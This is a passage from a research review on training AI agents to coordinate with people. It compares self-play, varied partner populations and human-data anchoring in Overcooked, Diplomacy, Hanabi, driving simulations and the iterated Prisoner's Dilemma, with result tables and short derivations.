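Because simulated games are easier to collect than human ones, Liang and colleagues trained the model on 100,000 simulated games and then steered it with a few human ones. They encoded the human games, averaged the results to get a typical human style z̄, and drew partners from a bell curve centred on z̄ instead of on zero. They also adjusted the decoder to the human games. They had 15 human games for Counter Circuit and 38 shorter ones for a new kitchen, Multi-strategy Counter. In the new kitchen, players can make onion soup or tomato soup, and adding the wrong ingredient can ruin the dish.

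They tested nine agents with 80 people. The table gives the average scores for six of the agents. In the "maximum-entropy" population, agents earn extra reward for behaving differently from each other.

| Training partners | Human data | Counter Circuit | Multi-strategy Counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play population | no | 26 | 34 |
| Maximum-entropy population | no | 76 | 64 |
| GAMMA model of the maximum-entropy population | no | 81 | 88 |
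| Clone of human players | yes | 54 | 85 |
| GAMMA model of human players | yes | 60 | 78 |
| GAMMA model of the maximum-entropy population, steered with human games | yes | 91 | 93 |

This time, the clone-trained agent scored at least twice as much as Fictitious Co-Play in both kitchens, the reverse of what Strouse and colleagues had found. Liang and colleagues' implementation of Fictitious Co-Play used 8 self-play agents with three versions each, a quarter of the original number of partners. But in Strouse and colleagues' own tests, cutting the population from 32 to 8 reduced deliveries only from 10.6 to 9.1, so the smaller population is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Each team's version of the other's method did worse than the other team's own tests would suggest, and neither result shows which method is better in general.

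The maximum-entropy population is better evidence for training without human data. It clearly beat the human clone in Counter Circuit but clearly lost to it in the more complex kitchen. But Liang and colleagues also trained an agent with a generative model of that population, still without human data. The added variety made up for the lack of human games, and this agent scored 88 in the complex kitchen, about the same as the clone-trained agent's 85.

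Some populations contain the wrong kind of variety. Liang and colleagues tested the method from *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, which looks for conventions that work badly with each other. In Multi-strategy Counter, the method never found a strategy that used tomatoes, and its agent scored 27 with people. Using a generative model trained on the method's games, which included no tomato soup, raised the score to only 35.

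Liang and colleagues relied on human players for these comparisons because an agent trained with one clone can exploit the same weaknesses in another. This is also a reason for caution about the larger gains that Carroll and colleagues found with their proxy.

### Changing the kitchen as well as the cook

All of these agents trained in the same kitchen where they later played with people. Jha and colleagues tried the broader training that Carroll and colleagues had suggested in 2019. They wrote a program that can generate more than 10¹⁷ solvable kitchens, and trained an agent in self-play across them, leaving out the five standard kitchens. In this method, which they call cross-environment cooperation, the agent's only partner is a copy of itself, but it can't rely on a routine such as walking to the third square from the left, because the next kitchen may have a wall there.

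In Counter Circuit, agents trained only in that kitchen followed fixed routes. An agent that went clockwise played badly with one from another run that went anticlockwise. An agent trained in the varied kitchens could work with either. It moved around more of the kitchen and spent the most time near the pots, onions and plates. In 100 newly generated kitchens, Fictitious Co-Play agents trained in a single kitchen scored zero.

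Jha and colleagues then had 80 people play, half in Counter Circuit and half in Coordination Ring. The agent trained across kitchens scored significantly higher than Fictitious Co-Play (p < 0.001), even though it had never trained in either kitchen and Fictitious Co-Play had. It scored lower than E3T, which had also trained in the test kitchens. E3T is a self-play method that makes the training partner act partly at random and teaches the agent to predict what others will do.

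People nevertheless rated the agent from the varied kitchens as more adaptive and less frustrating than E3T, and it collided with them less often. Jha and colleagues suggest that adapting may have lowered the agent's score, because it also adapted to people who were using a poor strategy. An agent can score highly by doing most of the work itself while the person keeps out of its way, so the ratings matter as evidence of cooperation.

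In their first attempt to vary both partners and kitchens, they added E3T's random partner to the training across kitchens. The average score between separately trained agents in the five standard kitchens dropped from 131 to 28. They attribute this to the extra noise, which probably requires larger networks and longer training.

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) made the combination work in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*. Their method, Cross-Environment Co-Play (CECP), follows the two stages of Fictitious Co-Play but changes the kitchen throughout. They saved each of six self-play agents at an early, middle and late point in training, then trained a new agent with these frozen partners. The new agent also had to predict what the kitchen would look like one step later, which requires anticipating its partner's move.

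Zhang and colleagues tested CECP with 73 people, who each played in one of two kitchens, Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring. Each person played one game with CECP and one with each of five other agents, including Fictitious Co-Play, the maximum-entropy population and cross-environment cooperation. CECP scored significantly higher than all five. People also rated it as more adaptive, less frustrating and less likely to get in their way. None of the six agents had trained on human data, and CECP had never trained in either kitchen.

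CECP seems to adapt partly by estimating how skilled its partner is. Zhang and colleagues could tell from the agent's internal state whether its AI partner came from an early, middle or late point in training, and the estimate became more accurate during the game. With human partners, the estimate loosely matched the experience they reported. In one situation, the agent put its onion in the nearest pot if its partner was skilled, but walked to a fuller pot if its partner was a beginner, so that at least one soup would start cooking.

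A simpler task shows why varied environments alone were not enough. Two agents earn a reward only if they go to the same one of two locations, which change from game to game. Agents that had trained in self-play across many such layouts coped with new locations but did markedly worse with new partners. When both the partner and the locations were new, they scored about half as much as CECP. Changing the locations doesn't give new partners a shared way to choose between them, so an agent can still learn a way of choosing that a new partner doesn't follow.

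Training with a range of deliberately suboptimal partners is another way to add variety without human data. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) describes this method and reports significantly better results in Overcooked with 40 people.

### What human data still adds

Human data is not the only remedy for the habits agents learn in self-play, at least in a game like this. But nobody in the studies by Jha and colleagues or Zhang and colleagues played with an agent trained on human data, so such training might have improved the results.

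The most direct evidence on this comes from two agents in the study by Liang and colleagues. Both trained with a generative model of the same simulated population, and they differed mainly in whether human games had steered the model. The human games raised the score from 81 to 91 in Counter Circuit and from 88 to 93 in the more complex kitchen. By the study's standard errors, the first gain is nearly three times its margin of error, but the second is only slightly larger than its margin. A few dozen human games therefore seem to help even when an agent has already trained with a wide range of partners, but it is uncertain how much they help in harder tasks.

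Watching people play can also reveal behaviour that a simulated population lacks. A developer who had watched people play in Multi-strategy Counter would have seen some of them make tomato soup. Without data from human play, the developer has to hope that random starting points and rewards for variety will produce everything that people do. Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that a more complex game might require an unrealistically large population.

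They also point out that their method needs a known and fixed reward. In Overcooked, the designers supply one, and both players want as many soups as possible. If people approach a task in a way that the reward does not capture, an agent trained only on the reward may be a poor partner, however many simulated partners it has trained with. For example, a household robot rewarded only for speed could learn to clear a table quickly with any helper but put things where their owner can't find them.

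Overcooked is also an easy case because each player can see what the other is doing. An agent can find out within seconds whether its partner is walking clockwise, and separate self-play runs are likely to produce agents that walk in each direction. Those runs are much less likely to produce agents that know what a Hanabi player means by a particular hint, or what an English sentence means. Overcooked's successor, Overcooked V2, hides part of the kitchen from each player, so partners have to tell each other more. Chirra and colleagues have tested coding agents on it.

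## Learning while staying close to human play

In most of the Overcooked studies, human data affected an agent only through the partner it trained with. Penalising the agent itself for departing from how humans play tests more directly whether a learner can extract human solutions from data (premise 3) and whether those solutions last through further training (premise 4).

### Joining a group that already has a convention

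An agent can learn in self-play to drive perfectly well on the wrong side of the road. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, tried to prevent this with a handful of observations of the group that the agent was about to join. Each observation records a situation s and the action a that a member of the group took in it. In their method, an agent with policy π learns to maximise

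expected reward in self-play + λ · Σ log π(a | s)

where the sum runs over the observations and λ sets their weight. The second term is behavioural cloning. The observations are too few to teach the task, but they can tip self-play towards the group's convention when several conventions would earn about the same reward.

In one test, ten agents cross a grid to reach their goals, see only their immediate surroundings and lose points when they collide. Over 20 training runs, some groups came to drive on the left and others on the right. Lerer and Peysakhovich then trained newcomers to join a group that had finished training. A newcomer trained with 20 observations, two of each driver, fitted in with the other nine. A newcomer trained only to copy the same 20 observations drove badly.

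In a communication game, a speaker sees which of three landmarks is the goal and sends one of 20 symbols to a listener, who has to go there. With a different symbol for each landmark, there are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 possible codes, and agents from separate runs did not understand each other. A new speaker could learn its partner's code by copying alone, since it only has to match landmarks to symbols. Copying alone failed badly for new listeners, who also have to navigate, but self-play combined with a fairly small number of observations worked.

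The third game resembles the choice between the crate and the boxes. Two agents can each collect plants worth 1 point, or step on a stag at the same moment for 5 points each. Ordinary self-play did not lead to hunting in any run, so Lerer and Peysakhovich had to change the rewards during training to produce a partner that hunted. New agents that learned under the original rewards, with a moderate number of observations of this partner, often took up hunting. Paired with this partner, they earned more than two agents that had trained together by self-play. In this game, the observations helped the new agents reach a better convention as well as match their partner's.

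Lerer and Peysakhovich also proved a result for an idealised form of learning in which the players take turns switching to their best reply. In games where a convention becomes more attractive the more closely one's partner follows it, starting from observed actions never shrinks the convention's basin of attraction (the set of starting points from which learning reaches the convention), and the right observation enlarges the basin.

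All the groups observed in these experiments consisted of AI agents, so the experiments did not test how well people's habits suit machines. They do show that an AI agent can join a group of other AI agents by learning from a record of what the group does. The method assumes that the group has already settled on an equilibrium. Lerer and Peysakhovich left for later work the games in which someone gains by defecting.

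### What it costs to leave human play

Later researchers replaced the handful of observations with an anchor policy cloned from people. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, gave the penalty the form that the Diplomacy agents use. Suppose that people choose action a with probability τ(a), and that the agent expects action a to earn Q(a). The agent looks for the policy π that maximises

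Σ π(a) Q(a) − λ Σ π(a) log( π(a) / τ(a) )

The first sum is the expected value. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of π from τ, which is zero when the two policies are the same and grows as the agent favours actions that people rarely take. The number λ sets how heavily the objective penalises that difference.

At the best policy, the agent cannot gain by moving a little probability from one action to another. An extra bit of probability must therefore be worth the same amount, c, on every action:

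Q(a) − λ log( π(a) / τ(a) ) − λ = c

Solving for π(a) gives τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ), multiplied by a constant that is the same for every action. Since the probabilities have to add up to 1,

π(a) = τ(a) exp(Q(a)/λ) / Σ τ(b) exp(Q(b)/λ)

where the sum runs over all actions b.

Suppose there are two actions, with τ = (0.8, 0.2) and Q = (1, 1.2), so people prefer the first although the second is worth slightly more. The formula sets the odds of the first action against the second at 4 · exp(−0.2/λ). At λ = 1 the odds are about 3.3 to 1, so the agent chooses the first action 77% of the time. At λ = 0.1 it does so 35% of the time, and at λ = 0.01 almost never. If the two actions were worth the same, the odds would stay at 4 to 1 for any λ, so the agent would choose each action as often as people do. If people never took some action, τ(a) would be zero, and the agent would never take it either, however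 much it was worth.

In a coordination game, Q depends on the partner. Suppose both agents in the corridor have an anchor that keeps left 80% of the time, and both use the same λ. At λ = 0.3, the only stable outcome is for both to keep left about 99% of the time. At λ = 0.1, both keeping right is also stable, because keeping left earns almost nothing when the partner nearly always goes right, and the penalty is too small to make up the difference. With a small penalty, the agents therefore learn the human convention only if training starts close enough to it.

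Jacob and colleagues measured the trade-off in Diplomacy. With λ = 0.1, their agent predicted human moves about as well as the cloned policy did and scored 1.4 times as much against six clones. With λ = 0.001, it beat search without a penalty by about 5% in score and 6% in accuracy. Staying slightly close to human play did not lower the agent's score in that setting, though the opponents were clones of people, which favours an agent that expects human moves. In a more mixed pool of AI agents, with seats drawn at random, the penalised agent's average score was 32.9%, compared with 31.3% for its best rival without a penalty.

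Some researchers reverse the divergence, which penalizes the agent for dropping actions that people take rather than for adding actions that they don't. The exponential formula then no longer holds exactly, but Jacob and colleagues did not find the exact form critical.

### Diplomacy

DORA, the Diplomacy agent that learned without human data, had no anchor. It averaged 78% against top human players in the two-player version, after a correction for luck. With seven players, an agent as good as the others scores one seventh, or 14.3%. According to *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, DORA scored 11% among six copies of SearchBot, an agent built on human games, and SearchBot scored 1.1% among six DORAs.

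DORA's games against a separately trained version of itself are more informative about cooperation between AI agents. The researchers trained DORA a second time with different random numbers, then put one agent from one run in games with six from the other. The lone agent scored 7.5% when it came from one run and 3.2% when it came from the other. The two runs had reached different equilibria even though they used the same method, as in the corridor.

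*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy* presents Diplodocus, an agent with an anchor. During training, all seven players are versions of the agent, but each draws its own λ. Players with a higher λ represent people who stick more to human habits and look less hard for the best move. In a real game, Diplodocus models the other players as such a mixture, but its own λ is very low after the first turn, so it stays less close to human play than it predicts the others will.

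The researchers first tested it among AI agents, drawing the players in each game at random from a set of earlier agents. They then ran a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one AI agent, and the people did not know which player was the AI. Four agents played 50 games each.

| Agent | Use of human data | Average score among AI agents | Average score among people |
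|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | none | 13% | 13% |
| DNVI | first policy only | 15% | not tested |
| DNVI-NPU | first policy, which also proposes the moves throughout training | 20% | not tested |
| BRBot | cloned partners | 18% | 23% |
| Diplodocus-High | anchor, with higher λ in training | 28% | 27% |
| Diplodocus-Low | anchor, with lower λ in training | 29% | 26% |

Among the AI agents, a human starting point alone hardly helped. DNVI starts from a cloned policy and then trains without a penalty, and like DORA it moved further from human play as training went on. This is the best evidence in Diplomacy for premise 4, that an agent loses what it learned from people unless something preserves it. The comparison with Diplodocus is imperfect because Diplodocus also uses the penalty when it searches for a move during play.

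In the tournament, Diplodocus-High ranked first and Diplodocus-Low third among the 43 participants with at least five games. The margins of error are about four percentage points for these agents and larger for most of the people, so the tournament does not show that Diplodocus is better than the best human players, or even BRBot. Its lead over DORA is much larger.

But a high score in Diplomacy shows only that an agent can find allies and make use of them, not that the allies were better off. If a game ends in a draw, each player's score is the square of their number of supply centres, divided by the sum of all the players' squares. The seven scores always add up to 100%, so whatever Diplodocus gained, the others lost. Seven Diplodocus agents would average 14.3% however well they cooperated. The judgement of three expert players is better evidence of cooperation. They reviewed the tournament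 games without knowing which agent was which, and each named a Diplodocus agent as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

Players of the full game of Diplomacy also negotiate in words between moves. Meta's Cicero (2022) reached human-level play in this version by combining a language model with strategic reasoning. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, cite Cicero and the earlier Diplomacy work as evidence that staying close to human data makes agents fit people's conventions. Cicero's result is for play with people, so it doesn't show how several copies of Cicero would negotiate with each other.

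### Hanabi

In Hanabi all players share one score, so the score measures how well they cooperate. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, penalised departures from human play at three stages. First, they improved a cloned policy through search with this penalty, to get a better model of human players at different skill levels. They then trained an agent to play well with this model while staying human-like. Finally, they had the agent search during play, again with a penalty, because people get into situations that training did not cover. When paired with a varied group of people who were new to it, the agent did better than human experts did. In a second experiment, experts played repeatedly with this agent and with one that had simply trained with a clone, and they did better with the first.

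Few researchers can afford experiments like these, so Dizdarević and colleagues built the Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge. Its test partners are four bots, two for two-player games and two for three-player games. In Hanabi, a team scores zero after three mistakes. Bots trained by cloning alone did so in 11% to 18% of two-player games and about 70% of three-player games when they played with their own copies. After penalised self-play, this happened in fewer than one game in 200. The training also made the bots moderately less human-like. The two-player bots each predicted 63% of human moves, 3 and 8 percentage points less than their respective clones. Without the penalty, the same training produced agents that were weak, incompatible with people, or both.

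Dizdarević and colleagues also paired the bots with each other. The bots for each version of the game differ in their network design and in the strength of the penalty, yet scores stayed much the same whichever bots played together. DORA's two runs, in contrast, were not compatible with each other. Agents that learn separately can therefore become compatible by staying close to the same human play. The bots are not fully independent, though, because one team trained them all with the same method on the same set of games, which all follow the H-group conventions.

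Entrants to the challenge may use only 1,858 two-player games and 1,221 three-player games, a small part of the full collection. The table shows average scores with the bots on the first leaderboard, out of 25.

| Agent | Human data | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning | none | 21.0 | not tested |
| Agent trained with a clone | the released games | 19.4 | 11.9 |
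| Fictitious Co-Play | none | 14.0 | 11.6 |
| Self-play with a human anchor | the released games | 12.8 | 14.0 |
| Self-play | none | 10.2 | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1, with the conventions in its instructions | text | 9.9 | 14.6 |
| Clone | the released games | 2.1 | 3.3 |

The best two-player entry, off-belief learning, used no human data. It restricts which conventions an agent can develop, so that the agent avoids arbitrary ones that people are unlikely to use. Self-play with an anchor did much worse, although that method produced the bots, probably because the anchor was a weak clone. The clone averages 2 points, so it has learned little about the game, and staying close to it doesn't help much. With the full collection of games, an agent trained with a clone scored 22.6 in the two-player version, more than off-belief learning and almost as much as the bots score with copies of themselves.

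DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025, was the only entry that could read a description of the conventions. The description raised its two-player score from 5.4 to 9.9 but made almost no difference with three players. These scores come from 100 games rather than the usual 1,000, and the model is now old. Other developers combine the approaches by building Hanabi agents guided by code that a language model wrote.

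The challenge measures cooperation between AI agents, half of which imitate people. Dizdarević and colleagues checked that these bots give hints about as often as people do and know about as much about the cards they play. The researchers had not yet tested the bots with live players, which they call the ultimate test.

### Thirty minutes of human driving, or none

Driving is a harder case for the claim that agents need human data, because two results appear to contradict each other. Cornelisse and Vinitsky found that a small amount of human data made simulated cars much safer among human drivers. In another study, which Vinitsky also co-authored, cars that had never learned from a human driver beat all previous systems on three standard tests.

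Cornelisse and Vinitsky cloned their anchor from 30 minutes of recorded driving. They used recordings of the self-driving test vehicles that carried the sensors because those vehicles' positions are the most accurate, so the data may not be purely human. They then trained simulated cars in self-play, with a small penalty for driving differently from the anchor. A car earned 1 point for reaching its destination and nothing for keeping its distance or following the rules of the road, so any such habits had to come from the anchor. They tested the cars in 10,000 new traffic scenes, where each car drove either among copies of itself or among recorded drivers.

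| Policy | Reached goal, among copies | Collided, among copies | Reached goal, among recorded drivers | Collided, among recorded drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 49% | 14% | 44% | 14% |
| Self-play | 86% | 9% | 67% | 27% |
| Self-play with anchor | 87% | 6% | 76% | 15% |

When recorded drivers replaced the copies, the collision rate tripled for cars trained without the anchor and more than doubled, from a lower level, for cars trained with it. The gap was much wider where paths crossed. There, in the scenes used for training, cars without an anchor collided 40% to 65% of the time among recorded drivers, while cars with one did only slightly worse than among their own copies. Cornelisse and Vinitsky watched 50 scenes and found that the anchored cars anticipated other drivers better and kept more distance. Copies can drive very close together because each reacts exactly as the other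 would, but people need more room.

No people took part in these tests. A recorded driver follows the recorded path whatever happens, so it will run into a car that a person would have braked for. The recordings also don't show how people would respond to a strange manoeuvre.

In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving policy without any recorded driving. The policy controlled every road user in their simulator, Gigaflow, where up to 150 share a map. It drove 1.6 billion kilometres in training, then beat the best specialised system on each of three benchmarks, two of which use scenes recorded in real traffic. On one of these, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes. The researchers reviewed every collision and judged that five were avoidable and the policy's fault.

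### What explains the difference

The reward accounts for part of it. Gigaflow's agents earned reward for staying centred and aligned in their lane, and they were penalised for running red lights or stop signs and for braking or accelerating too hard. The designers wrote these human conventions into the reward instead of having the agents learn them from recordings. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues call their reward "minimalistic". Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) disagree in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*. They count nine separately tuned terms in Gigaflow's reward and describe such tuning as laborious and brittle. Both approaches therefore use human knowledge, and they differ mainly in whether designers write it into the reward or agents learn it from recordings. Designers can write a rule for stop signs, but it is less clear how they would write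 one for when to let another driver go first.

But Gigaflow's agents also learned habits that their reward did not specify, such as merging in turn where two lanes became one and sorting out gridlocks. People may have developed the same habits because they are sensible responses to the road, as the agents did. Where that is true, self-play can find the human solution without any human data.

Variety is another likely factor. Gigaflow gave every agent its own mixture of rewards, so some drove cautiously, some tended to run red lights and a few were willing to drive against traffic. No agent could see another's mixture, so each had to cope with drivers it could not predict. The varied partners in Overcooked had the same effect. In the 2024 study, all the cars pursued the same simple reward and met only copies of themselves.

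Cornelisse and Vinitsky also trained on a far smaller scale, using 140 million simulated steps and 200 scenes, and their cars were still improving when training stopped. Gigaflow ran for more than a trillion steps.

Finally, the tests differ. Gigaflow's benchmark scenes came from real traffic, but a formula controlled the other cars, so most of them could slow down for the car in front. On one benchmark they followed the paths of recorded drivers, and on another they followed the centre of the lane. The study's most striking figure, 17.5 years of driving between incidents, comes from a test in which the policy drove among copies of itself. It measures how well these agents drive with each other, and is much weaker evidence of how well they would drive with people.

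A 2026 study by Cornelisse and colleagues separates some of these factors. They trained cars for 20 billion steps, some with an anchor and some without. The cars gained 1 point for reaching the destination and lost 1 point for crashing or leaving the road, and the training did not deliberately vary driving styles. When driving among recorded drivers, the cars without an anchor collided in 2.7% of scenes, compared with 27% in 2024. The comparison is rough because the simulator, the training scenes and the choice of which car to test had also changed, but it suggests that much of the trouble in 2024 came from too little training.

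The anchor still reduced the rate of collisions that were the car's own fault, from 2.1% to 0.7% with 30 minutes of human data. More data brought no clear further gain. The remaining crashes were also milder. In one analysis, 23% of crashes without an anchor involved a change of speed of more than 15 miles per hour, compared with 2% of crashes with one. With only ten minutes of data, however, the total number of collisions went up. Even with 30 minutes, cars left the road in 1.4% of scenes, compared with 0.6% without an anchor.

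Much of the benefit seems to come from patience. An agent that values early rewards more than late ones will hurry. The cars without an anchor drove fast and swerved around the recorded cars, finishing their trips in 38 steps on average, compared with 64 for the anchored ones. A designer who noticed this could penalise haste directly, as Gigaflow penalises hard acceleration, but anchoring to human data reduces haste even if the designer hasn't noticed it.

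It is less certain why 30 minutes of data are enough for driving while more than a thousand games are too few for Hanabi. One possible reason is that a simulated car can learn most of what it needs from the map and its own collisions, so the data only has to correct its driving style. In Hanabi, an agent has to learn the conventions from the data.

Researchers have not settled on either approach. *TerraZero* (2026) argues that an anchor keeps self-play from exploring beyond the recorded driving. Whether it does depends, by the penalty formula, on λ and on how much better the alternative is. The anchored cars in the 2024 study still improved on their data. They left the road in only 2% to 4% of cases, whereas replaying the recorded actions in the simulator took cars off the road more than 12% of the time. *SPACeR* (2025) uses a large model of human driving as the anchor, while *SHRED* (2026)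 trains cars, cyclists and pedestrians together with no demonstrations. Gigaflow has not been easy to reproduce. The models in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026), part of a project that aims to put a self-play policy on the roads of Tartu in Estonia, did not reach its performance.

When cars in the 2026 study drove among their own copies, the anchor reduced collisions from 1.0% to 0.2%, so staying close to human driving did not make these AI agents worse at dealing with each other. But a model that had learned mainly by imitation, from 52 days of driving, collided in 6.1% of scenes when it controlled every car, compared with 4.4% when it drove among recorded drivers. Although it resembled human drivers more closely than the anchored cars did, it collided more often among its own copies.

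## What copying people does and does not teach

A clone can cooperate as often as people do, but in different situations. This matters most in social dilemmas, where people usually respond to what their partner has just done. If the recorded pairs nearly always cooperated, the data contains few examples of people responding to a partner's defection, and a learner needs those examples to learn how to keep cooperation going. Social dilemmas are therefore a hard test of premise 3, that a learning system can extract human solutions from data.

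### Forgiving a defection

Suppose two agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly, and each looks only at the other's last move. An agent cooperates with probability p if its partner has just cooperated, and with probability q if its partner has just defected. If each cooperated with probability x in the last round, each now cooperates with probability px + q(1 − x). In the long run this probability stops changing, so

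x = px + q(1 − x), which gives x = q / (1 − p + q)

With p = 0.95 and q = 0.05, the agents almost play tit-for-tat, the strategy of copying the partner's last move. Their long-run rate of cooperation is 0.05/0.10, or 50%. Each agent nearly always returns cooperation, but an accidental defection starts a run of retaliation that lasts until one of them cooperates by accident. If each agent forgives 30% of defections (q = 0.30), the rate rises to 0.30/0.35, or about 86%. Game theorists call this strategy generous tit-for-tat.

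A short test would hardly distinguish the two pairs. Two rounds after both agents cooperated, the unforgiving pair cooperates about 91% of the time and the forgiving pair 92%. After ten rounds, the rates are 67% and 86%. Counting how many recorded moves each agent predicts correctly would not distinguish them either, because both kinds of agent are most likely to defect after a defection, so their best guesses are identical.

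Data on how people respond to defection is also scarce. In a group that returns cooperation 99% of the time and forgives 30% of defections, about 97% of all moves are cooperative. Only about three in 100 recorded decisions follow a defection, and there is about a one in three chance that people retaliated all three times. A clone trained on that sample could learn that people never forgive. Two such clones would cooperate for a while, but a few accidental defections would eventually leave them both defecting permanently.

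A clone that learns only the overall rate cooperates 86% of the time whatever its partner does. Two copies of it cooperate as often as the forgiving pair. But with the payoffs given earlier for the Prisoner's Dilemma, a partner that always defects against this clone earns about 1.29 points a round, more than the 1 point for mutual cooperation. The forgiving agent's response depends on what its partner does, which makes cooperation worthwhile for the partner: constant defection earns only 0.45 points a round, while constant cooperation earns about 0.93.

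Agents that keep learning can also lose the habit of returning cooperation. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) simulated agents that adjusted their responses to cooperation and defection as they played. When the researchers disturbed populations that had settled on generous tit-for-tat, those with varied learning speeds always went back to reliably returning cooperation, but those whose members all learned at the same speed never did.

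### Cloning decisions from the Prisoner's Dilemma

Lin, Bouneffouf and Cecchi (2020), in *Online Learning in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma to Mimic Human Behavior*, gathered 168,386 decisions from experiments where people played for real money. They kept the 8,257 sequences of play with a full history, trained their agents on 8,000 and tested them on the other 257. In the human games, cooperation fell slowly from about 70% to about 40%.

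During training, the agents received a reward for matching the human choice. The results depended on the learning method:

| Learning method | What it takes into account | What the clones did |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-armed bandits | Only which action has earned more reward | The best two followed the human decline |
| Contextual bandits | Also the recent moves | Mostly settled on a fixed rate of cooperation |
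| Reinforcement learning | Also how a move affects later situations | Always defected |

The two bandit algorithms that followed the decline, epsilon-greedy and UCB1, ignore what the partner has done. Lin and colleagues suggest that people may ignore it too, but a falling average is not enough to establish this, because people who respond strongly to each other could produce the same curve. For example, if people start by cooperating 70% of the time, then cooperate 85% of the time after their partner cooperates and 10% after their partner defects, their cooperation rate falls to about 42% nine rounds later.

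The averages can mislead in another way. Two of the algorithms had low prediction errors although they had learned nothing and chose at random, because their constant 50% was never far from a rate that fell from 70% to 40%. Lin and colleagues therefore checked the course of each game as well as the error.

Some agents trained on the same human records always defected, while others cooperated about as often as people. None of the tests measured whether any agent cooperated in the same situations as people. The algorithms were simple, though, and a large network trained to predict each move from the whole history might well learn when people cooperate, if the data contains enough defections.

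### When a perfect copy still fails

More data of the same kind may not help. In *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024) consider a navigation app that learns to recommend routes by copying an earlier version. If every driver follows the recommendations, the new app only needs to match the old one on the roads where the old one sent people. But a busy driver may turn off a long route, and the new app then has to make recommendations in a situation the old records don't cover.

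Tang and colleagues proved that this gap can be as large as possible. In the game they constructed, the learner matches the expert exactly in every situation the expert reaches, yet a participant can still gain by deviating. That gain grows in proportion to the length of the game. Unlimited recordings of the expert would not close the gap, because the expert's play never leads to the situation where the learner fails.

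Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026), in *Matching Multiple Experts*, worked out when copying is safe. An exact copy recovers the expert's equilibrium if the expert's play reaches every possible situation. A nearly exact copy is also safe if each expert's behaviour is the best choice whatever the others do, because nobody then needs to know how the others would react. Cooperation in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma does not meet this condition, because it benefits a player only if the partner responds to it.

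A better learning algorithm cannot remove this limit if the data stays fixed. Freihaut, Cevher and colleagues (2025) proved in *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* that behavioural cloning already improves with more demonstrations at the best possible rate. The limit depends on how well the demonstrations cover the situations that a deviation would lead to.

The alternative is for the learner to choose situations and ask the expert what it would do in them. *Learning Equilibria from Data* (Freihaut, Viano and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, gave an algorithm for this that needs about 256 times as many queries to halve the allowed error. The later algorithm needs only about four times as many. To get the same kind of information about people, researchers could pair them with a scripted partner that sometimes defects and record how they respond.

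### Watching a group that already cooperates

These results cover the worst case, and human partners may be more forgiving of an imperfect copy. In *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations*, Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok (2024) asked what an AI could learn by watching a group whose members already cooperate well. They later illustrated the problem with a hospital example in *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate in Populations* (Bandyopadhyay, Çelikok and Loftin, 2025). Two surgeons who have never met can operate together because they learned the same conventions in training. An AI working as the second surgeon has records of past operations, but doesn't know whether its new partner prefers to work fast or cautiously.

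In the model, two players choose among N actions in each of T rounds. Each has a private type, such as a preference for speed, which determines their payoffs. The researchers make two assumptions about the group:

- **Consistency.** Each member does nearly as well as if they had played the best single action throughout, given the moves their partner made. The shortfall is called regret, and it averages at most ε per round.
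- **Compatibility.** Any two members do nearly as well together as in some efficient equilibrium, meaning one that no other equilibrium improves on for both players.

Both hold with probability at least 1 − δ. Compatibility is close to premise 2, that human behaviour contains solutions that work. The theory assumes this and concerns how much data it takes to use those solutions.

The proposed strategy is to imitate and then commit. For the first m rounds, the AI copies what a member of the group would do, which is enough for the pair to reach a good arrangement. It then calculates a fixed strategy, possibly with some randomness, and keeps to it. A partner who gives the best reply to this strategy earns at least as much as they did from the play so far. A consistent partner will either continue with the arrangement or find something better for themselves.

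Loftin and colleagues measure success by how far the partner falls short of what they would get in the efficient equilibrium that is worst for them. After the AI has watched K games, the expected shortfall is at most

2δ + E(K) + (2(T − m)/T + 1)ε

where E(K), the error from imperfect copying, is at most

N^(2(m+1)) · |Θ| · m² · log(K) / K

and |Θ| is the number of types. The error shrinks as K grows, but the first factor rises exponentially with the number of rounds the AI has to copy. Each round can go N² ways, and what a person does next may depend on everything so far. With two actions, the factor is 256 for three rounds of copying. If the AI imitated for 20 rounds, it would be more than four trillion.

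Neither assumption is enough alone. A group that is consistent but not compatible may have settled on a poor arrangement, and then an AI can't learn a better one from the group's records. In a group that is compatible but not consistent, one wrong move could lead a partner to retaliate for the rest of the game, so the AI would have to copy the group perfectly. Even if both assumptions hold, an AI without data can fail, because members may recognise each other's types through an arbitrary opening sequence of moves that an outsider could only guess.

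The same three researchers applied the theory to AI assistants in *Social Cooperation in Conversational AI Agents* (Çelikok, Bandyopadhyay and Loftin, 2025). In their hypothetical example, an assistant hands out work unfairly to people who have mentioned personal constraints, so the team stops mentioning such constraints. Conversations among people might contain nothing like this, so an assistant trained on them might not learn to ask. The researchers conclude that direct imitation, including fine-tuning on example conversations, may be the wrong objective. An assistant could instead aim for outcomes that are good for its partner over the whole relationship, with imitation as a starting point.

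The difficulty is smaller in practice than the huge numbers suggest, because a neural network can generalise between similar histories, while the model treats every history as unrelated to the others. But the theory also underestimates the difficulty in one way, because it assumes that the records reveal each player's type, and real logs seldom include what people wanted.

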